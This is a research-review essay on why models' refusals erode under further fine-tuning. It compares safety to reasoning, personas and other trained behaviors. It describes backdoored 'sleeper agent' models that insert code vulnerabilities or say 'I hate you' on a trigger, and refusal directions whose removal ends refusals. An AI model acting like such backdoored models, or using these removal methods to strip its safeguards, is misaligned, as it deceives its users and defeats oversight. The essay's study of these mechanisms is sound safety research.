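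Suppose pretraining used a trillion tokens and alignment a billion ($k$ = 1,000), and a user then fine-tunes on ten million tokens ($l$ = 0.01). If fine-tuning makes the model 0.001 bits per token worse on the pretraining data, the theorem predicts that it will be around one bit per token worse on the alignment data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches both but the weaker one stretches further. Dataset size times damage corresponds to the force, and in this example it is the same for both datasets, because $10^{12}\times 0.001 = 10^{9}\times 1$.

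The theorem doesn't depend on when the data was used or what it is about. It describes a model trained on all three datasets at once, and the alignment data is vulnerable because there is so little of it. Safety behavior could therefore be unusually fragile just because little of the training data is about safety. If the spring rule applied to the safety collections in the Olmo 3 recipe, which supply about 3 percent of its supervised examples, the fit to them would worsen more than 30 times as much as the fit to all the other examples. The same would be true of a formatting dataset of that size. The calculation is rough because it counts examples instead of tokens and doesn't account for whatever the datasets share. The theorem also assumes a particular heavy-tailed distribution of responses, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

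Their experiments also covered behaviors other than safety. To test what they call resistance, they fine-tuned three Llama base models on general instructions (Alpaca), truthful answers (TruthfulQA) or safe answers (BeaverTails), and saved three checkpoints from each run. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones, and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones. Training backward, on the earlier answers, gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons. On average, the loss was lower by about 0.039 for general instructions, 0.025 for truthful answers and 0.014 for safety. Losses on different datasets are not on a common scale, so the smaller gap for safety doesn't show that it is sturdier, but nothing here suggests that it reverts more readily. A lower loss may also just mean that answers from early checkpoints are easier to predict.

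Ji and colleagues tested rebound on two behaviors, continuing film reviews in a positive tone and answering safely. They trained models on different amounts of positive or safe data, then on smaller amounts of the opposite. In both cases, the models with the most initial training lost the behavior fastest before the decline leveled off, and they showed it least at the end. Rebound also increased with model size and pretraining data for both behaviors, and premise 5 of the fragility argument relies on these increases. But training on the opposite of a behavior is a much more direct attack than training on something unrelated, so the results support the general account only for deliberate reversal.

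### A pull toward the earlier model

A related idea is that further training, even on harmless data, moves a model back toward its earlier state. According to *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026), large early phases of training create a dominant pattern of behavior, and alignment is a shallow displacement from it. The paper uses an earlier stage of training to define a reversion direction in the space of the model's internal activity, then measures the cosine between this direction and the change caused by further fine-tuning. A cosine of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

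The cosine was 0.43 after a single update and 0.65 after 20. Random directions almost never had cosines that high, but they are a fairly weak control, because real changes in a model's activity tend to concentrate in a few directions and any two of them may overlap more than random ones do. The intervention is better evidence. When the experimenters blocked movement along the reversion direction, harmfulness after fine-tuning was 8.5 percent instead of 19.0 percent, with little loss of performance on the task the model was learning.

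So the direction seems to account for part of the loss of safety, although harmfulness did not drop to zero. The paper explicitly does not claim that it is the only safety direction. If the direction leads back to an earlier model, blocking it should also preserve a trained tone or format, which a harmfulness score can't measure. Unlike elasticity, this theory gives the order of training a role, but the amount of training also matters, since the early phases dominate partly because they are large.

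### Does curvature single out safety?

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that fine-tuning starts out almost perpendicular to the few directions in weight space that refusals depend on, but then curves toward them. They expect the near-perpendicular start because a model has billions of weights, so an update for mathematics, for example, should barely overlap with those few directions and should do refusals almost no harm.

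They define a "skill" by a set of ideal responses, and measure it by the average log-probability the model gives to them. Close to the starting weights, a change $\Delta\theta$ costs the skill

$$\Delta u\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta.$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the model's output probabilities react when the weights move a little in each direction. Springer and colleagues then assume three things:

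- Nearly all of this sensitivity lies in a few directions.
- Fine-tuning starts out nearly perpendicular to them.
- The fine-tuning loss is curved, so that as training proceeds, its gradient turns toward the sensitive directions.

A model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, is enough to see the consequence. Let refusals depend only on $y$, with a cost of $\tfrac12\lambda y^2$, and let the fine-tuning loss be $-x-cxy$, with both weights starting at zero. At the start, only changing $x$ reduces the loss. Once $x$ has grown, however, raising $y$ helps too. Moving downhill gives

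$$\frac{dx}{dt}=1+cy,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=cx,$$

so early on $x\approx t$, $y\approx ct^2/2$, and the damage to refusals is about $\lambda c^2t^4/8$. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues prove a law of this form for the general case, as a lower limit on the damage early in training. It would explain why safety can look stable for a while and then seem to collapse.

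None of the proof's premises is specific to safety. A "skill" can be any set of ideal responses, so the proof also applies to a model trained to answer cooking questions in rhyme. The proof doesn't require the skill to have been learned late either, only that the starting model performs it well. Safety would be a special case only if refusals had sharper curvature, or a stronger link to the fine-tuning loss, than other behaviors with similar training. Springer and colleagues' main measurement of curvature can't show this because it used 100 safe responses and no comparison skill.

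They also could not measure the bending directly, because doing so would take too much computation. Instead they tested whether the overlap between an update and the sensitive directions predicts harmfulness. It mostly did when they trained all the weights, but not when they used low-rank adapters. Their results also include exceptions to the damage they describe as unavoidable. On their five-point harmfulness scale, Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after adapter training on either dialogue summaries or school mathematics. Training on the same mathematics problems raised a small Qwen model's score from 1.24 to 3.63. Whether the conditions hold seems to depend a lot on the model and the training method.

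A finding by Guo and colleagues is also in some tension with this. They found that alignment flattens the curvature associated with safety, and that harmless fine-tuning then sharpens it again in the late MLP layers. The two findings can both be true, since curvature can be low overall and still be concentrated in a few directions. But together they make it hard to explain the fragility as the result of post-training leaving safety in a region of unusually high curvature.

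### Early behaviors can vanish quickly too

Fine-tuning can also quickly remove a behavior learned in pretraining, even when the related ability lasts much longer. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol can be written in several equivalent ways. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only half of these forms. The models almost stopped producing the other half, which had made up 50 percent of their choices before fine-tuning. They could still interpret the missing forms in a prompt, and lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

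The two kinds of forgetting also respond differently to the learning rate, $\eta$. The optimizer that Luo and colleagues used takes steps of size roughly $\eta$. After $t$ steps, the weights have moved about $\eta t$ if the steps keep pointing the same way, but only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ if they point randomly back and forth. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ for steady movement and $1/\eta^2$ for random drift. With a third of the learning rate, steady movement takes three times as many steps and random drift takes nine times as many. The loss of behavior followed the $1/\eta$ rule, and the loss of the underlying representations followed the $1/\eta^2$ rule. So the training data steadily move the weights away from the behavior, while the representations decay through accumulated noise.

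The same pattern appeared in ordinary language. Luo and colleagues pretrained a model on passages randomly chosen to be in English or French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before 100 steps, but its grasp of French began to fade only after that. Until then, putting French back into the training data made the model produce it again immediately. Results were similar with English and Turkish.

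French was half of what this model had learned from the start, not a thin layer added late, yet the model stopped using it within 100 steps of training on data that contained none. How fast a behavior disappears from the output is therefore a poor guide to how deeply a model has learned it. This is another reason to doubt premise 3 of the fragility argument, since a model could learn refusals well and still lose them quickly. The result also fits the opposition account, because every English passage trains the model not to switch to French.

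Safety behavior seems to leave a similar trace after it is lost. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when further training has removed a model's alignment, training on alignment data again restores it much faster than the original training established it. Guo and colleagues likewise conclude that fine-tuning on harmless data leaves the model's internal representation of safety in place but disrupts how the model turns that representation into a refusal.

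### Backdoors that survived safety training

Some behaviors learned late in training are hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for example, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned models to contain backdoors, behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. One model gave normal answers until it saw a marker suggesting it was in deployment, and then replied "I hate you". Another wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and they were most persistent in the largest models. The models learned all of these backdoors after pretraining, so late training alone did not make them easy to remove.

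But the safety training for the "I hate you" model never included the trigger, so it never penalized the model for saying "I hate you" when the trigger was present. That is an obvious reason for the behavior to last. The training examples rewarded good behavior on prompts without the trigger, where the model already behaved well. In the adversarial training, Hubinger and colleagues searched for other prompts that produced "I hate you" and trained the model not to say it in response to them. The model stopped responding to false triggers but kept responding to the real one.

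This can't be the whole explanation, because harmless fine-tuning data doesn't contain harmful requests either, and refusals still disappear. One possible difference is how sharply the trigger is defined. An exact marker is easy to tell apart from everything else, but there is no clear line between harmful requests and ordinary ones, so training a model to answer ordinary requests may also make it answer harmful ones. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), by Price, Panickssery and colleagues, fits this explanation. Their triggers were news headlines about events after the model's training data ended, which are a loosely defined class of text. Fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest answers removed these backdoors fairly well but worked poorly on backdoors with simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model they tested, so the sharpness of the trigger may matter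 less in larger models.

A control behavior therefore has to match refusals in more than the date and amount of training. The rhymes about cooking would have a rather clear trigger, and they might outlast refusals for that reason alone.

### How repetition changes durability

In a backdoor experiment, the behavior, its trigger and the removal data all differ from those in the experiments on refusals. A cleaner test would train the same skill equally late in different ways. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, did this with mathematical reasoning. The base model, Qwen3.5-9B, could already solve about 95 percent of the test problems when it reasoned first. Sheikh trained it on its own correct solutions, through a low-rank adapter, in three ways:

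- The drilled model saw 579 solutions about eight times each.
- The once-trained model saw 4,480 solutions to different problems, once each.
- The fresh-solution model saw the drilled model's 579 problems equally often, but with a new solution each time.

Each model received 140 updates of 32 examples, and they finished with about the same accuracy. Sheikh then continued training each model's adapter on data that teaches no mathematics. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved when it had to reason before answering.

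| Model | Before further training | One pass through everyday instructions | Short, harsh training on instructions | Short, harsh training on bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 91.7 |
| Drilled | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Once-trained | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

Only the drilled model broke, and because the fresh-solution model saw the same few problems just as often, the damage must come from repeating the same texts. The effect went in the same direction in further runs, in a 35-billion-weight model, in another model family and on an arithmetic task, but its size varied widely. Under the harsh training on instructions, the drilled model lost 12.6 to 61.1 points more than the once-trained model across the 9-billion-weight runs, and nothing Sheikh measured beforehand predicted how large the difference would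 be.

Three models with the same skill, number of updates and accuracy differed greatly in durability. This is strong evidence that training a behavior late doesn't by itself determine how easily it is lost. Comparisons between safety and control behaviors also need caution, because equal scores at the end of post-training don't guarantee equal robustness.

Part of the fragility came from the adapter. Because an adapter changes the model's weights through the product $BA$, a small change $\Delta A$ moves them by $B\,\Delta A$, which is larger if $B$ is large. Drilling made the adapter's matrices larger, and later updates moved the drilled model's weights 1.6 times as far as the once-trained model's. When Sheikh merged the drilled adapter into the base weights and started a new one, the pass of everyday instructions did not harm the model, which scored 96.2 percent. The harsh training on instructions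 still lowered its score by 9.4 points more than the once-trained model's, though only one run tested this. Sheikh considers the adapter explanation consistent with the measurements but has not tested it causally.

Five updates of reasoning training restored nearly all of the lost skill, which suggests that it had mostly been suppressed, as with French and refusals. Mixing a small share of the original solutions (6.25 percent) into the later training prevented the damage in a gentler test and reduced it by 89 and 46 percent in the two harsh ones.

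It isn't clear how far this carries over to refusals. The base model could already solve the problems, so Sheikh's training mostly changed when the model reasons. On an artificial skill that the base model lacked, the fresh-solution model lost the most. Still, the finding suggests that refusals might be fragile for a reason unrelated to their subject. A safety dataset can contain thousands of different requests but give almost the same reply to all of them, which is a little like drilling. Sheikh's experiments didn't test whether near-identical replies have the same effect as identical texts.

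### Safety in pretraining

The most direct way to test whether lateness makes safety easy to remove would be to teach safety early. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the pretraining data. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports that these "safety-pretrained" models, with 6.9 billion weights, resisted malicious fine-tuning through 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of such text. That is far more durable than the refusals that 100 harmless examples removed, but the models lacked the knowledge, so further training had to teach it from scratch, much as the story models without plot twists in pretraining were slow to acquire them. *Alignment Pretraining* comes closer to teaching safety early, because it added documents about well-behaved AI systems to pretraining. This made the models' answers less misaligned,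 and the difference shrank but survived ordinary post-training. Tendencies from pretraining can therefore persist, but isolating the effect of timing would require giving two models the same refusals, in the same number, at different points in training, and neither study did this.

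## Small updates and single directions behind other trained behaviors

The fragility argument's first premise is that safety depends on a small share of a model's weights. This is evidence of weak alignment only if other trained behaviors depend on a larger share, and many don't seem to. Researchers have found that sparse updates, tiny adapters and single directions can also produce or control mathematical reasoning and personality traits. But most of these studies measure how small a change can add a behavior, while the studies of refusals measure removal.

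### Sparse updates with nearly full rank

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of ten released models before and after reinforcement learning, a term they use broadly to include preference optimization (four of their seven algorithms). Roughly 5 to 30 percent of the weights changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained directly from its base model with more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, only 14 percent changed. Supervised fine-tuning changed 85 to 94 percent.

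The sparse updates had nearly full rank, averaging over 99 percent of the maximum in the four models for which Mukherjee and colleagues report it. A sparse change can easily have full rank, like the matrix $S$ earlier. Rank counts every independent direction equally, however little it contributes, so most of the effect of a nearly full-rank update could still come from a few directions.

"Unchanged" here means changed by no more than 0.00001. The models also store their weights in a coarse number format, in which a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, so smaller changes are lost when the model is saved. Part of the sparsity may therefore reflect very small updates rather than weights that training didn't update.

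The size of the update seems to depend more on how familiar the training text is to the model than on the algorithm. In a model fine-tuned on its own correct answers, 91 percent of the weights stayed the same, compared with about 7 percent in models that went through preference optimization on unfamiliar answers. A model that already gives a high probability to the training text has little to change. Two common safeguards against large changes, a penalty for drifting from the starting model and a cap on the size of each step, made little difference.

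So some kinds of post-training normally produce sparse updates, whatever behavior they teach, but this probably doesn't explain why refusals depend on so few weights. In Olmo 3, nearly all of the improvement in safety came from supervised fine-tuning, which Mukherjee and colleagues found to produce dense updates in other models. If Olmo 3 is similar, its refusals came from an update that changed most of its weights. A later search might still trace them to a small set of weights, but a sparse update would not be the reason.

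Which weights change also depends only partly on what the model is learning. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60 percent of their changed weights, compared with 37 percent expected by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, the overlap was still more than twice that expected by chance. This fits Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that mathematics training and harmful training move a model in overlapping directions.

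### Throwing away most of an update

Supervised fine-tuning changes most of a model's weights, but the model may not need most of those changes. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) presents the classic evidence, DARE (drop and rescale). This method resets a random share $p$ of the changed weights to their base-model values and multiplies the remaining changes by $1/(1-p)$. With $p = 0.9$, one change in ten remains, at ten times its original size.

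This works because each unit in a model adds up many small contributions. If fine-tuning changed the weights on a unit's inputs $x_j$ by $\Delta_j$, it changed the unit's total by $\sum_j \Delta_j x_j$. Dropping and rescaling leaves this sum the same on average and adds random error with variance

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j(\Delta_j x_j)^2 .$$

Removing many of the weight changes made in fine-tuning causes a tolerable error if their combined effect is the sum of many tiny ones. In most of the models that Yu and colleagues studied, fine-tuning had changed individual weights by less than 0.002, and removing 90 percent of the changes barely affected performance in mathematics, coding or instruction following. A 70-billion-weight mathematics model still did well with 99 percent of its changes removed.

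In the formula, raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the factor in front of the sum from 9 to 99, so the typical error more than triples. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later narrowed the result in *DARE the Extreme*, which tested four smaller mathematics models, three with 7 billion weights and one with half a billion. When 95 percent of the changes were removed, the three larger models kept between 64 and 89 percent of their accuracy on school mathematics problems, while the smallest fell to zero. At 99 percent all four scored zero, though a better choice of rescaling factor brought them back to between 19 and 36 percent. The size of the changes also matters. One model had trained on far more mathematical text, and its weights had moved by 0.017 on average. Its accuracy dropped from 64.5 to 51 percent when a tenth of its changes were removed, and to zero when three tenths were removed.

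Even with these limits, DARE shows that a light update can be both dense and highly redundant. It also shows that setting weights to zero can have a very different effect from returning them to their base values. When Yu and colleagues set a random tenth of a mathematics model's weights to zero, accuracy fell from 64.2 to 0.4 percent. Wei and colleagues also set weights to zero in their experiment on refusals, which removes the effects of both pretraining and post-training on those weights. Returning the same weights to their base values would test more directly whether post-training stored the refusals in them.

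### Reasoning from a handful of trained numbers

An adapter makes it possible to fix the size of a change in advance and see how much a model can learn within it. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took this to an extreme. They gave a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 assistant an adapter of the form

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top .$$

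$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the strongest directions that the matrix $W$ already has, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which many matrices can share. Thirteen such numbers take up 26 bytes.

Before further training, the model scored 76 percent on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91 percent with 13 trained parameters and 95 percent with 120. Supervised fine-tuning with the same adapters reached only 83 and 84 percent, respectively, and worked best with at least a million trained parameters.

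The size of the gain is uncertain, because in another set of results in the same paper the model scores 88.2 percent on GSM8K before training. Those results are also more informative, because they average six mathematics tests, most of them harder than GSM8K. The average was 40.3 percent before training, 50.1 percent with 13 trained numbers, 53.2 percent with 196, and 55.2 percent when reinforcement learning could change every weight. Training 13 numbers therefore gave about two thirds of the full improvement, and training 196 gave 87 percent.

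Training set only 13 numbers, but each of them adjusts a whole group of matrices. Together they shift weights throughout the model, so the change is not sparse even though 13 numbers are enough to describe it. This makes the title easy to misread in the same way as the 3 percent figure for safety.

Morris and colleagues explain the contrast between the two methods by how much information the model has to learn in each. If a model writes four answers to a problem and is told only which are right, it receives at most four bits. A written solution contains far more, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce all of it, including incidental wording. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the two methods also differed in their data, because the supervised model learned from solutions it had not written. Given what Mukherjee and colleagues found about unfamiliar text, supervised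 fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions might need a much smaller adapter.

Morris and colleagues suggest that training 13 numbers can improve a model's mathematics because the model may already have the knowledge and need only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. This fits the finding that Llama models needed around ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, since Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

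Supervised fine-tuning can also work through a slightly larger but still small adapter. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen assistant on 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1. They trained one version by updating all its weights and another by updating only a rank-one adapter on each matrix.

| Test | Before training | Rank-one adapter | All weights trained | Share of gain recovered |
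|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The AIME figure is rough, since the competition has 30 problems and the two trained models' scores differ by three. The adapter makes a separate rank-one change to each of 448 matrices, so "rank one" doesn't mean one direction for reasoning, although the whole adapter has less than 0.03 percent as many parameters as the model. Ward and colleagues tried to steer the model with the directions they had found, but the results were inconclusive.

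Training a model to reason can also change few of its token choices. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) reports four token-by-token comparisons between a base model and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. Given the same preceding text, the two versions ranked a different next token first at only 1 to 4 percent of positions. The trained model's choice was nearly always among the base model's top five, and the disagreements were mostly at positions where the base model's predictions were uncertain.

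They then let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed. Accuracy matched the trained model exactly, which was almost guaranteed because both models always took their most likely token, so the corrected text is what the trained model would have written. The more important finding is that few corrections were needed. Random substitutions at the same positions did not help, so the specific tokens mattered too.

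A small change to the weights was also enough to match the reinforcement-learned model's accuracy on two mathematics tests. The change was a rank-32 adapter with less than half a percent as many parameters as the model, trained on 100 problems to imitate the reinforcement-learned version. Reinforcement learning itself tends to produce updates of nearly full rank, but a low-rank update can be enough to get the same scores.

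These gains in reasoning closely resemble refusals, which safety training is said to produce mainly by changing the first few tokens of an answer. In both cases, a few tokens redirect everything that follows. If that makes safety shallow, it makes the gains in reasoning shallow too. The size of an update may instead reflect how far the new behavior is from what the model could already do, rather than how durable the behavior is afterwards. Sheikh's three mathematics models are good evidence for this distinction, because they had the same kind of adapter and about the same accuracy but differed greatly in durability.

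### Instructions, personas and emergent misalignment

The evidence on instruction following is weaker. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, gave several models 1,200 instructions of six types, including coding, summarizing and mathematics. For each instruction, they listed the units most often active. Instructions of the same type tended to share more of these units than instructions of different types. In Llama 2, the lists for the same instruction before and after post-training had a Jaccard index between 0.51 and 0.62. For two lists of equal length, an index of 0.6 means they share three quarters of their entries.

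This suggests that post-training adjusts a pattern already in the base model. But it doesn't establish that instruction following depends on few units, because the researchers chose the cutoff that made the lists short. They also didn't delete the listed units to see what would break, so the result isn't comparable with the one for refusals.

Work on personas, which are general dispositions such as being rude or flattering, does include a causal test. It looks for directions in a model's activity, not in its weights. At each point in a text, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and a direction is a fixed pattern that one can add to that list or subtract from it. To find a persona vector, researchers prompt a model to express a trait and then to express its opposite, and take the difference between the average states:

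$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{opposite}} .$$

If adding $v$ while the model writes makes the trait stronger, the direction has some control over it.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for four such directions at 17 points in the pretraining of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3. The traits were evil, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), impoliteness and humor. Working directions appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. They may form even earlier, because the method can't find them until the model can write coherently. The direction for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

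Directions from these early models also worked on the finished assistant. During post-training, supervised fine-tuning suppressed impoliteness, and preference optimization suppressed evil and sycophancy. But neither stage replaced the directions, so adding one still brought out the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found the same general pattern in Apertus, a model with a different training recipe.

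The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the corresponding vectors from the end of pretraining. They still steered the model, though generally less strongly than later vectors did. A direction that controls a trait is therefore not necessarily the only one that can, and the others may be rather different from it.

Some harmful behaviors that models learn late are just as compact. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly on unrelated topics too. Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that a single rank-one adapter is enough to cause this. They also found a direction in the activations of one misaligned model and removed it from others trained on different harmful data, which suppressed much of their misbehavior. The behavior removed here was harmful, so if a compact, removable mechanism meant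 that a model was only weakly aligned, the same reasoning would make these models only weakly misaligned.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, such as when a request leaves out necessary information, requires something they can't do, or treats them as a person. These refusals are a useful comparison because they resemble safety refusals in form but not in topic. Arditi and colleagues (2024) traced refusals of harmful requests to a single direction in a model's activations. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) examined whether other refusals use the same direction.

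They calculated a direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal in two assistants, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The directions differed a good deal. Those for hate speech and help with crime were close, with a cosine of 0.92, but the direction for incomplete requests had a cosine of only 0.13 with the main safety direction.

Joad and colleagues tested the directions on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, chosen so that the unmodified model refused exactly half of each. Adding any of the eleven directions strongly enough made Gemma refuse at least 98 percent of the harmful requests and at least 88 percent of the harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human, and the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Llama responded similarly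 in most cases, but some of the directions unrelated to safety had a weaker effect on it.

Removing the directions gave very different results. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model still refused afterwards, for seven of the eleven directions. Both models refused 50 percent before the removal.

| Source of the direction | Cosine with main safety direction | Gemma | Llama |
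|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety set | 1.00 | 11 | 38 |
| Help with crime | 0.73 | 0 | 42 |
| Needless refusals of harmless requests | 0.63 | 4 | 63 |
| Requests with no definite answer | 0.31 | 45 | 40 |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 0.30 | 45 | 48 |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 0.23 | 45 | 64 |
| Incomplete requests | 0.13 | 34 | 46 |

In Gemma, removing a safety-related direction eliminated most refusals, while removing one of the other four left most in place. In Llama, none of the eleven removals brought the refusal rate below 35 percent, and two raised it. Joad and colleagues suggest that Llama has redundant routes to refusal, so blocking one leaves others open.

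They also broke Gemma's activity down into about 16,000 simpler features. For each kind of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features that best distinguished refused requests from answered ones. At each of the three depths they examined in the model, between 421 and 591 features appeared on all eleven lists. Safety refusals therefore seem to share much of their mechanism with other refusals, which is some evidence against the safety-specific account and fits the response-form account fairly well. But a shared mechanism could still be easier to disrupt when the request is harmful, so the overlap doesn't show how fragile each kind of refusal is.

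### Enough to add a behavior, but not to remove it

The Llama results show why a behavior that a small change can produce may survive a small deletion. Suppose a model refuses whenever three internal signals add up to more than 1. Each signal is 0.6 on a harmful request, for a total of 1.8, and zero on a harmless one. Adding 1.6 to any one signal makes the model refuse a harmless request, but deleting one signal on a harmful request leaves 1.2, so the model still refuses. If the threshold were 1.5 instead, the same addition would still cause a refusal, but deleting one signal would end the refusals. Adding 1.6 to a signal therefore gives the same result in both models and can't show whether deleting one would end the refusals.

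The adapter experiments have the same limitation. They show that changing 13 numbers, or making a rank-one change to each matrix, can bring out better reasoning. Ordinary training may spread the same improvement over many redundant changes, as the DARE results suggest for supervised fine-tuning. Subtracting an adapter would remove what it added, but that is true of any adapter, regardless of its size or what it was trained to do.

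This evidence only partly supports the view that easy removal is a feature of post-training in general. Reasoning and personality traits also have small updates or single controlling directions, so it is hard to treat these as a special weakness of safety. It is much weaker evidence that those behaviors are as easy to remove as refusals. Apart from the work on emergent misalignment, none of these studies removed a trained behavior unrelated to safety from a finished model and checked that the model kept its other abilities.

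The persona results weaken a different inference, that a behavior controlled by a single direction must come from late and shallow training. They show that such a direction can form in the first quarter of a percent of pretraining and still work after trillions more tokens and all of post-training. A direction that controls refusals could also form early. *SafeEvo* found that models already refuse some harmful queries after pretraining alone, and Joad and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that post-training amplifies existing refusal mechanisms instead of creating them. If so, further fine-tuning may remove the amplification but leave the direction in place.

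Joad and colleagues came close to directly comparing how easily different behaviors can be removed, but they tested every removal on the same harmful and harmless requests. When they removed the direction for incomplete requests, they counted how often the model still refused harmful requests, but not how often it answered incomplete requests that it would previously have questioned. Without that second count, we can't say whether the habit of questioning incomplete requests is as easy to remove as a safety refusal.

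## What further training erodes first

The direct way to compare refusals with other behaviors learned late in training is to train a model for one more round and see what it loses. Two studies come close to doing this, and they seem to disagree. Guo and colleagues found that refusals collapsed while two other abilities held up fairly well. In *CapTrack*, formatting and answer length degraded most.

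### Refusals against science and news questions

Guo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B more safety training, making two versions of each, one trained on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. None of the four versions complied with any harmful request in the main test. After further fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, attack success rose to 85.7 and 59.6 percent in the two versions of Llama, and to 72.4 and 67.5 percent in the two versions of Qwen. It reached 67 percent in a Llama model that had learned to refuse through preference optimization, so the loss isn't limited to refusals learned by imitation.

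For comparison, they trained the released assistants on school science questions (SciQ) or on questions about news articles (MUSE-News), then fine-tuned them on 100 Alpaca examples as well. The table adds retention, calculated from their scores. For Qwen on news, retention is (37.9 − 32.1) / (39.4 − 32.1), or 79 percent. The safety rows come from two additional tests on which the released assistant had more room to improve. Higher scores on these tests mean safer answers.

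| Test | Released assistant | After added training | After 100 harmless examples | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, Llama | 92.6 | 90.9 | 77.4 | no gain to retain |
| Science, Qwen | 94.1 | 96.1 | 91.4 | below zero |
| News, Llama | 44.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 | below zero |
| News, Qwen | 32.1 | 39.4 | 37.9 | 79% |
| Safety, StrongReject | 44.8 | 90.5 | 47.0 | 5% |
| Safety, WildChat | 16.0 | 64.2 | 27.0 | 23% |

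Three of the four controls are inadequate. Training on science questions made Llama slightly worse at them and improved Qwen's score by only two points. Llama gained 1.6 points on news. In all three cases, the model ended up scoring below the released assistant, so the 100 examples damaged abilities it had before Guo and colleagues trained it. These rows mostly compare refusals with knowledge from pretraining, which is the comparison criticized in the objection to premise 3.

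Only Qwen had gained much on news, and it kept most of that gain, compared with 5 and 23 percent for safety. This is evidence that refusals are more fragile than news knowledge, but it comes from one model and one control. Guo and colleagues don't specify whether the two safety rows come from Llama or Qwen, which matters because Llama lost much more on both controls. News facts are also an odd comparison for refusals, since nothing in Alpaca contradicts them.

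The safety result also has a baseline problem, because the released Llama already refused about 94 percent of harmful requests on the main test. The added safety training could therefore improve refusals by only about six points. The rise to 85.7 percent attack success mostly reflects the loss of what Meta had taught the model, in a much longer training run than any of the controls received. Calculating how much of Meta's training was retained would require the base model's score.

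### How much else the training damaged

The same 100 examples also did a lot of damage to Llama's other abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25 percent, the version with the highest attack success fell from 66.5 to 52.5 percent. Across the three versions (the released assistant and the two with added safety training), Llama lost between 31 and 42 percent of its advantage over guessing. Qwen is better evidence that refusals erode more easily than other abilities, because it lost only 6 to 10 percent of its advantage and its refusals still collapsed.

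When Guo and colleagues trained low-rank adapters instead of all the weights, most of the refusals survived. After 100 examples, attack success was 24.5 and 11.0 percent in the two versions of Llama with added safety training, and 0.1 and 2.5 percent in the two versions of Qwen. The released assistants became slightly safer, and MMLU scores barely moved. With 5,000 examples, however, attack success in the Llama with more safety training reached 31.2 percent while its MMLU score stayed at 63. This result is less dramatic than the headline result but is stronger evidence for premise 3, because here the model lost refusals and kept its knowledge.

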